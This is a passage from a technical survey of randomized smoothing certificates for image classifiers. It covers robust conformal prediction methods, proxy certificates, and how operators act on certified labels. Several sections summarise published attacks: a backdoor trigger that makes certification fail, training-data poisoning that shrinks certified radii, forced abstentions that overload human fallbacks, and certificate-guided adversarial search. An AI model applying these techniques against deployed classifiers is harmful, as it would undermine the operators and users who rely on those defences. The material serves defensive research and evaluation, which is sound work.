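Suppose the score is the vote share, the calibration set has 19 photographs, and the user wants 90% coverage. Since 0.1 × (19 + 1) = 2, the threshold q is the second-lowest true-label score. If the lowest true-label scores are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.25, then q is 0.12. A new photograph of a dog gets vote shares of 0.90 for "dog", 0.06 for "wolf", 0.02 for "fox" and 0.01 for each of two other classes. Only "dog" reaches the threshold, so the prediction set is {dog}.

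If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its true-label score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true label only if that score takes one of the two lowest places, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, and independent draws from one source satisfy this.

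The argument does not require f to be accurate. A poor classifier still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger. For the model that labels everything "cat", the true label gets no votes on nine images in ten, so the threshold is zero and every set contains all ten classes. Smoothing gives the same model the largest radius that sampling allows. Users can therefore learn from a large set, but not from a radius, that f cannot reliably separate the listed classes.

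The coverage guarantee of plain conformal prediction fails under attack because an altered image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 classifier and found that very small changes to the images brought coverage close to zero.

### Extending coverage to attacked images

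Smoothing limits how far an attack can lower the true label's score. Let x be the clean image, y its true label, and x′ an altered version within ℓ2 distance r of x. Let S(x, y) be the average score of y over the noisy copies of x, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with a vote share, Φ⁻¹(S) changes by at most r/σ between x and x′. The coverage guarantee follows in four steps.

1. By the conformal theorem, S(x, y) ≥ q with probability at least 1 − β.
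2. By the smoothing bound, Φ⁻¹(S(x′, y)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(S(x, y)) − r/σ.
3. Whenever S(x, y) ≥ q, it follows that S(x′, y) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). Call this lower threshold q_r.
4. If the system returns every class whose score is at least q_r, the set for x′ contains y with probability at least 1 − β.

In the worked example, with σ = 0.5, protection up to r = 0.25 lowers the threshold from 0.12 to 0.047, and the set for the dog photograph becomes {dog, wolf}. Protection up to r = 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.015 and adds fox to the set.

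The user does not need to have the clean image or know whether someone has altered it. But y is the label of the clean image, so the method assumes that any alteration has not changed what the picture shows.

Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021. They treated the average scores as exact, although a system can only estimate them from a sample. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, Yan and colleagues later found that correcting for sampling error made the sets so large that they contained every class. Three newer methods address this problem.

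### The whole score distribution

CAS, the 2024 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, uses the full distribution of scores over the noisy copies instead of only the average. Kumar and colleagues had used the full distribution in the same way to certify confidence. Suppose "fox" scores exactly 0.05 on every noisy copy. For an attack of size r = σ, the average alone gives an upper bound of 0.26. The full distribution keeps the bound at 0.05, so "fox" is easier to exclude.

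CAS produced smaller sets than Gendler and colleagues' method at every radius tested, and the difference grew with the radius. It used 10,000 noisy copies per image. One version of CAS computes its bounds on the calibration images in advance, which avoids bounding all 1,000 classes for every new ImageNet photograph.

CAS can also protect the calibration set. In a CIFAR-10 test, an attacker who changed the labels of two calibration images reduced ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 85.9%. The protected version kept coverage at 90.1%, but its average prediction set grew from 1.41 to 1.62 classes. Protecting against changes to the images can require much larger sets, which average 7.3 of the ten classes if the attacker may alter every calibration image by up to 0.25.

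### One binary certificate

BinCP, the method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, checks whether a class scores above a cut-off τ on each noisy copy of an image, and uses the share of copies that pass as the conformal score. They set τ so that, on about 90% of calibration images, at least 60% of the copies pass for the true label. To protect against attacks, the method lowers the required share once, for all images and classes. At σ = 0.5, the required share falls from 60% to 40% for r = 0.25 and to 23% for r = 0.5, before a further correction for sampling.

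BinCP needs only one bound, whereas CAS needs a separate one for at least every calibration image. BinCP can also use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives tighter limits for yes-or-no data when samples are few. On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small sets with about 150 noisy copies, while CAS's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. On ImageNet, CAS with 2,000 copies returned all 1,000 classes at 90% coverage, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the two methods at 85%.

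### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce the number of noisy copies to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher target:

raised target = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − β) + r/σ).

For 90% coverage under attack at σ = 0.5, the raised target is 96.3% for r = 0.25 and 98.9% for r = 0.5. If the set for a noisy copy of a clean image contains the true label with probability c, an attack of size r can lower this probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). This bound is convex in c, so its average over all images is at least its value at the average c. Since the average c is at least the raised target, coverage under attack stays at 90% or above.

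The next table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with a 90% target. Zargarbashi and colleagues report BinCP's sizes as differences from RCP1's, so the values in the BinCP rows are RCP1's sizes plus those differences.

| Method | Noisy copies | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP1 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| BinCP | 30 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| BinCP | 100 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 10 |
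| BinCP | 150 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| BinCP | 200 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

One copy does about as well as 100 to 150 at the smaller radii. RCP1 jumps to ten classes at r = 0.75 because the calibration set is too small. The raised target at that radius is 99.73%, which requires at least 369 calibration images, but the experiment used about 205.

RCP1's sets on ImageNet were much larger, again with a 90% target.

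| Radius r | Average set size | Coverage on unaltered images | Sets with one class | Sets with at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 92.1% | 13.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 96.4% | 8.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage on unaltered images exceeds 90% because the sets are built to allow for an attack. An average of 98 candidates is too many for most uses, but it shows how little can be guaranteed about the true label with this classifier at r = 0.5. In the first table, smoothing certified more than half of ImageNet predictions to that radius.

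RCP1 makes larger networks practical. With a diffusion denoiser and a transformer, processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each image and 71 minutes with 128 copies. However, the prediction sets vary more between draws of noise, and the guarantee for attacked images holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the system has to draw fresh noise for every image.

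### Average coverage and individual images

All these methods give a marginal guarantee, which means coverage is an average over images. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a method could miss the true label of every cat and still reach 90% coverage. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set of a few hundred images may be somewhat below 90%.

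An ordinary smoothing certificate is a per-input guarantee about g's predictions around one particular image. Conformal prediction gives no per-input guarantee about the true label, so a user who receives {dog} cannot conclude that this photograph shows a dog with 90% probability. In tests of RCP1, sets with at most ten classes contained the true label more often than the target rate, but this was measured on ordinary images and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

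The exchangeability assumption also means that the guarantee holds against an attacker who alters images that arrive in the ordinary way, but not against one who chooses which images arrive. If the sets miss the true label on 10% of clean images, an attacker who finds those images and submits only them reduces coverage to zero without altering them.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a related calibration method to reduce the computation needed for stability certificates. Its method, ProxC, replaces the full smoothing certificate with a quick test, called a proxy, that adds noise to the image once and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold.

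ProxC sets the threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred clean images. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an altered image whose prediction differs from the clean image's, which can happen only if the clean image failed the full certificate. ProxC therefore chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the clean images that failed, with an allowance for attacks of size r. On average over images, false approvals then make up at most a chosen share of all inputs, 5% in most of the tests.

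ProxC does not need labels for the calibration images, because it compares one prediction with another. It therefore gives a marginal guarantee of stability but not of correctness. The following results are for ImageNet at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

| Method | Approved | Approved and correct | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |

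The proxy test takes one run, and the other 50 determine the predicted class. False approvals made up 2.3% of all images, but about one in seven approved labels was wrong. A second mode computes the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This mode approved 72.4% of the images with 829 runs on average.

The proxy becomes less useful as r grows. At r = 0.5, it approved 29.0% of the ImageNet images, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate. At r = 0.75, calibration failed, so the proxy approved no images. Its error rate also varies by class. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, false approvals made up 12% of the approvals for cats and deer, but less than 4% for ships.

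### Spoofed images and the limit r

The guarantees hold only for perturbations up to the chosen radius r. GhostCert's example has a distortion of 4, so a conformal set built for r = 0.5 has no guarantee for it.

The set could even contain only the wrong class. In that example, all 1,000 noisy copies received the same wrong label at σ = 0.5, so every other class, including the true one, has a vote probability of at most about 0.007. That is too low to enter the set at the threshold of 0.015 from the worked example for r = 0.5. A threshold calibrated on ImageNet might be much lower and admit more classes, but nobody seems to have run robust conformal prediction on GhostCert's images.

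Raising r to 4 does not help, because it would lower the threshold in the worked example from 0.12 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. No practical number of votes is enough to establish that a class has a smaller share than that, so every set would contain every class. Each set would include the true label but give the user no information about which class it is.

ProxC would probably also accept such an image, because an attack that pushes the classifier towards the same wrong label on every noisy copy tends to raise the score that the proxy checks.

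### Detectors and confidence thresholds

A system could instead try to recognise images with spoofed certificates and reject them. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether detectors of unusual inputs or confidence thresholds catch such images.

A confidence threshold can work well on ordinary images. In ProxC's CIFAR-10 tests at r = 0.12, about 10% to 11% of the images with proxy scores between 0.66 and 0.88 were false approvals, compared with 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth. Spoofed images are a harder case because the Shadow Attack raises the same score that the threshold is applied to.

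Out-of-distribution detectors look for images unlike the training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, showed that attackers could easily fool the leading detectors of the time, even with small changes that left the content of the image intact. They greatly improved detection by training on altered versions of both ordinary and unusual images.

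Other researchers have built detectors with certificates. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reported that certified defences were still not competitive with adversarially trained models when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) added a diffusion denoiser to improve detection under attack. These certificates also apply only within a stated distance, and spoofing attacks change inputs by much more than the usual certified distances.

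A detector can satisfy a valid guarantee on one kind of error and still be useless. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector called WARDEN by moving unusual inputs step by step towards their nearest normal neighbours. WARDEN's average false-positive rate stayed between 4% and 6%, as its certificate required, but its true-positive rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

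He, Li and Song came closest to a direct test. Their second network recognised OptMargin images by the distances at which the predicted class changed. OptMargin was not designed to produce a large certified radius, so its images probably lie closer to a class border than spoofed ones. A direct test would set a detector to accept, say, 95% of ordinary images and then count how many Shadow Attack and GhostCert images it accepts. The test would also have to let the attacker adapt to the detector, since an attacker who can compute the detector's gradients can add the detector's score to the attack's objective.

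## Acting on certificates in a running system

An operator who deploys a smoothed classifier must decide how to act on a certified label, what to do when the procedure abstains, who may see the radius, and what to tell users. Attackers can exploit a poor decision on any of these even if every certificate is true.

### Using a certified label

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the usual rule. The operator picks a radius r in advance. The system certifies each image as it arrives, uses the label if the certified radius is at least r, and abstains otherwise. It can certify the received image instead of the original because ℓ2 distance is the same in both directions. Other kinds of change are less symmetrical. For example, if an attacker may insert words into a text, the certificate for the received text has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

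This rule stops attacks smaller than r from changing an accepted label, but it still accepts labels that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Operators should use their own labelled images to measure what share of certified labels are wrong, and weigh that share against the harm an error would do. If errors would do too much harm, certified labels need another check, such as a human reviewer or a conformal prediction set, however large their radii.

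Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, a rate of about 785 images a day on one graphics card. If a system certifies every image, anyone who can submit images can therefore overload it without altering any of them. Lin and colleagues report speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4, but their method replaces most of the votes with an approximation.

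Certifying a test set once and then running the classifier without certificates takes less computation than certifying every live input. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call this offline certification. They point out that its results hold only while live images resemble the test images, and that an attacker can make the live images differ.

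The operator also has to set the failure probability α according to the number of images being certified. At α = 0.001, a system that certifies a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average. With the same number of noisy copies, a much smaller α lowers the maximum radius only slightly. *LipNeXt* objects that lowering α takes far more copies, but that matters only to a user who needs the very largest radii.

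### How an attacker forces an abstention

When a system abstains, something else has to handle the input, and an attacker may try to force this. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans every submission for malware and sends those it can't certify to human reviewers. An attacker who causes enough abstentions can delay everyone's updates. In their other example, a self-driving car returns control to the driver whenever it can't certify a traffic sign, so an attacker can disable self-driving by putting a sticker on the sign. If the fallback is a simpler model, forcing an abstention also lets the attacker target a weaker classifier.

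Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attacker can cause an abstention without leaving the certified region. Within the radius, the correct class is sure to keep more than half of the votes, but its majority may be slight. PREDICT, the fast procedure that returns a label without a radius, then abstains because the lead is too small to distinguish from chance. They suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

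That smaller radius depends on the number of votes. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph "dog" and the rest "wolf". At σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.64. The table gives the distance within which PREDICT still returns "dog" about 99.9% of the time, even under the worst possible attack.

| Noisy copies | Distance within which PREDICT reliably answers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 |
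| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |

An operator who uses 100 copies to save time therefore leaves most of the certified region open to forced abstentions.

An attacker can force abstentions more easily when the system requires a minimum radius r. An attack can lower σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by as much as its own size, so if r is 0.5, an attack of 0.14 on the dog photograph may be enough to make the system abstain. Guaranteeing an answer under every attack smaller than ε requires an original image with a radius of at least ε + r, so an operator who sets r equal to ε needs original images with a radius of at least 2ε.

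On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly certified 46% of images to a radius of 0.5 and 37% to a radius of 1.0. Apart from sampling error, a system that abstains when the certified radius is below r = 0.5 is sure to keep giving the correct label under attacks smaller than 0.5 on only the 37%. On the 9% certified to 0.5 but not to 1.0, an attacker may be able to make the system abstain but can't make it accept a wrong label.

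### Backdoors in the certifier

Larger attacks can also cause abstentions, as GhostCert did on up to 84% of images in one setting. Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare for this during training by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Most backdoors make the network give a particular wrong label, but this one makes certification fail.

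The attack used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image as its trigger. It added a few images with the trigger to the training data, each with a random label. The network can't learn a consistent answer for such images, so its scores for the classes stay close together, and the certifier can't prove that the leading class stays ahead. Images without the trigger are almost unaffected, so ordinary tests reveal little.

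Before poisoning, the certifier proved 88.3% of predictions on triggered images of handwritten digits stable under changes of up to 0.02 of the brightness range per pixel. This share fell to 8.9% when Lorenz and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 0.5% of the training set, and to 3.5% when they added 1%. Another run with the same settings as the 1% run gave 15.6%. In that run, the share for ordinary images fell only from 87.5% to 86.6%.

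An attacker who supplies the finished network can do more by changing the training objective itself. Lorenz and colleagues used this method to build a network that classified 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, but none of those predictions were certified at the largest pixel limit they tabulate, compared with about 95% for an undamaged network. On German traffic signs, poisoning 1% of the data cut the certified share from 83% to 41% for a network trained to be certifiable.

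Three existing defences against backdoors did not solve the problem. Two failed to detect the backdoor, which does not favour any particular class. The third removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer but raised the certified share on triggered digits to only 38%, compared with 91% on ordinary digits.

In one exception, networks trained to be certifiable at large pixel limits kept certifying triggered digits, with 93.6% certified at the largest limit in the table. Accuracy on triggered digits averaged 8.8% across these networks, so most of those certificates were probably for wrong labels, which is worse than abstaining. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this training rewards robust answers so strongly that the network outputs an arbitrary label when the true one is unclear.

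All these results come from certifiers that use bound propagation. Lorenz and colleagues think that similar backdoors would "likely" work against randomized smoothing. The noise would not hide the trigger, because a white 4 by 4 square on a black background has an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times a σ of 0.5. But smoothing counts only the label the network gives each noisy copy, so a network that scores all ten digits almost equally could still give most copies the same label. The smoothed classifier would then certify an arbitrary label instead of abstaining. Finding out which happens would require an experiment on a smoothed classifier.

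### How much the fallback must handle

Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect of abstentions with two formulas. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, then

average accuracy = (1 − a) · (model's accuracy) + a · (fallback's accuracy),

average cost = (model's cost) + a · (fallback's cost).

The model's cost appears in full because the system always runs the model first.

In the ImageNet test in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ordinary smoothing with a required radius of 0.5 abstained on 45% of unaltered images and was right on 87% of the others. With a fallback that is right 60% of the time, the whole system would be right about 75% of the time. An attacker who forced abstention on every image would reduce this to 60%.

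Suppose the fallback is a team of people who need five seconds per image, and 10,000 images arrive each hour. Without an attack, 4,530 images an hour need review, which keeps about six people busy. If an attack makes the system abstain on every image, the review takes 14 people. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the full load, which seems right wherever outsiders can submit images. An operator who can't afford that many reviewers needs a safe default, such as refusing the request, and should expect attackers to trigger it.

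A sudden rise in abstentions is also worth an alarm. The cause could be an attack or something like dirt on a camera lens, but either needs attention.

### Poisoned data and smaller radii

An attacker who can alter training data can also shrink the certified radii. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) attacked smoothed classifiers by altering the training images of one class without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, they changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 of the brightness range, or about eight steps out of 255. People who inspected the training set would see normal-looking images with correct labels.

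Training with noise already resists ordinary poisoning. An older poisoning method lowered a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the targeted class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but a noise-trained network's accuracy on that class fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. Mehra and colleagues therefore designed their poison to work against noise training. Their method repeatedly trains a network on the poisoned images, measures the average certified radius of the target class, and adjusts the images to reduce that average.

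The table gives their results for the class "ship". Misclassified images and abstentions count as zero in the average. MACER is a training method that directly enlarges the certified radius.

| Training method | σ | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Correct and certified, clean | Correct and certified, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
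| Noise | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 75% | 42% |
| MACER | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| MACER | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 73% | 65% |
| Adversarial with noise | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |
| Adversarial with noise | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 66% | 49% |

In the first row, the value drops from 0.52 to 0.06 because fewer ships get the correct label and the mean radius of those that still do falls from about 0.61 to 0.22. Mehra and colleagues report reductions of more than 30% overall. Every CIFAR-10 test exceeds that figure, but the reduction was 25% to 27% on handwritten digits with adversarial training.

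The attack is easiest to see with two classes of points on a line and a classifier that puts its border midway between their averages. If the attacker moves the left-hand class's training points left by some amount, the border moves left by half that amount. The real points of that class haven't moved, so they now lie closer to the border and get smaller radii. Mehra and colleagues measured a similar effect in neural networks. At σ = 0.25, the average distortion needed to change a ship's label fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

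Poison designed for one training method also worked on the others. Mehra and colleagues did not test on ImageNet because the repeated training would have taken too much computation.

This damage shows up on ordinary test images, unlike a backdoor, which stays hidden until the trigger appears. An operator with a trusted set of labelled images can find the damage, but only by checking each class separately. If one of ten classes falls from 0.52 to 0.06, the average across all ten drops by less than 0.05. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) recommends protecting training data with access controls, validation and records of where the data came from.

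### Who may see the radius

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues argue against showing users the certified radius next to the label, because an attacker who knows the radius can skip the region within it. Their Certification Aware Attack uses this information in a two-stage search for small adversarial examples.

They report that the attack produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median distortion was more than 10% lower. On CIFAR-10, it found the smallest example of any attack tested for 87% of images at σ = 0.5 and 92% at σ = 1.0. The next table compares the attack with a standard gradient attack on the same smoothed classifiers.

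| Dataset | σ | Success, certificate-guided | Success, gradient attack | Median distortion, certificate-guided | Median distortion, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

The medians cover only successful attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the success rates are nearly equal, so the comparison is fair, and the certificate-guided attack has a modest advantage. On ImageNet it failed on almost half of the images, probably the harder ones, so much of its apparent advantage there may come from excluding those images.

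Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius while publishing the vote shares would not help, because anyone who knows σ can compute the radius from them. Their attack beat the alternatives even when it had to estimate σ. They haven't tested how well their advice works, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a substitute model and attack it instead.

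Withholding the certified radius does little against an attacker who has the network, since that attacker can run the certification procedure privately. It matters more against outsiders who can only submit images. NIST distinguishes attackers who can see a model's confidence scores from those who see only its labels and are therefore more restricted. Publishing the radius would give outsiders such a score. Maho and colleagues' label-only attacks needed distortions far larger than the certified radii, which suggests that withholding the radius is worthwhile.

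Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a system. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues want to restrict certificates to people with trusted access, but they also call for open code that others can audit. They point to OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy whose contributors check both code and proofs.

An operator can open the system to audit without showing users the radius of each image. It can publish the code, the settings and the results on a whole test set without revealing the radius of any particular image. The system can log each radius for auditors and apply the threshold r itself, so that users see only a label or an abstention. Auditors also need access to the network, because a table of results would not expose false certificates like those Voráček and Hein showed a classifier can obtain on known test images through rounding errors.

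### The dispute over "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues' position paper, which warns of "security theater", also presents the opposing view that any improvement helps, even an incomplete one, and that researchers write for technical readers who can judge what a theorem covers. Defenders of smoothing can add that the theorem's guarantee holds exactly as stated. Cohen and colleagues define a certifiably robust classifier as one whose prediction is verifiably constant around an input, without mentioning correctness.

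Neither side disputes the theorem, so most of the disagreement is about how researchers and vendors describe certificates. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "certified" makes teams complacent, but the position paper includes no measurements of this effect. Researchers could test for it by showing some operators the word "certified" and others "stable within 0.64", then counting how often each group skips a further check.

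Part of the dispute is about how useful the method is. A certificate makes an attack harder only if the radius is large compared with the changes an attacker can hide. Goodfellow and colleagues got a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon by changing each value in the image by 0.007. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that change has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify is 1.91. Smoothing may still resist the attack in practice, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

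Cullen and colleagues also argue that using certificates may compromise security because attackers can exploit them. That argument applies mainly to certificates that outsiders can see, and the operator can keep them private. Their criticism of the word "certified" is stronger. A more accurate message to users would be "Small changes to this image would not alter the answer, but nobody has checked that the answer is right." Users should also know that an abstention isn't a sign of an attack.

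### Standards and deployments

NIST lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient to attacks on a model's inputs. It notes that smoothing typically certifies only some inputs, and that all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards. It lists robustness certificates as an experimental measure for reducing risk and also as a source of risk, because attackers can use them to find changes just outside the certified region.

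The ISO/IEC standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Its contents list has separate headings for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, each with its own criterion. A claim of conformity therefore needs to name the property that was proved.

Cullen and colleagues write in their position paper that ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and NIST's AI risk framework both call for continuous monitoring and assessment. They suggest that smaller organisations may satisfy an auditor just by recording certificates, while larger ones will have to decide how a certificate's radius should affect their other checks.

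As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a commercial product that relies on randomized smoothing certificates. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification remained at low technology readiness levels. Lin and colleagues' tests on small computers are a research demonstration.

NIST describes a real system with a similar fallback, a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation, and such changes can easily exceed any practical ℓ2 radius. NIST also reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. An operator who expects attackers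 like these also needs other defences, because ℓ2 certificates address a different threat.

### What a report of a certificate should state

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports its results carefully. It compares certified accuracy with accuracy under real attacks, which was higher in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. It cautions that the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit while the certificates use ℓ2, and that one figure counts only inputs the classifier originally got right while the other counts all of them. It also states that each certificate is based on 200 noisy copies. With α at 0.001 and the σ of 0.25 used there, 200 copies can't certify a radius above 0.46.

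Anyone who publishes a certificate should state the following.

- **Norm:** the measure of distance that the radius uses, and the scale of the pixel values.
- **Noise level σ:** without it, a reader can't convert the radius into a share of the votes.
- **Sample count:** the number of noisy copies used to choose the class and to certify it.
- **Failure probability α:** the value used, and whether it applies to one image or to a whole batch.
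- **Ceiling:** the largest radius these settings allow, so that readers can recognise a unanimous vote.
- **Label check:** whether anyone compared the label with the true one. If nobody did, the report should give the share of certified labels that were correct on labelled test images.

For a photograph that received 90,000 of 100,000 votes for "dog", the entry might read: "The predicted class is dog. The prediction stays constant for ℓ2 changes below 0.63, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The test used noise with σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100,000 to certify it, and α = 0.001 for this image. The largest radius these settings can certify is 1.91. The label was not checked. In testing, 87% of labels certified to at least 0.5 were correct."
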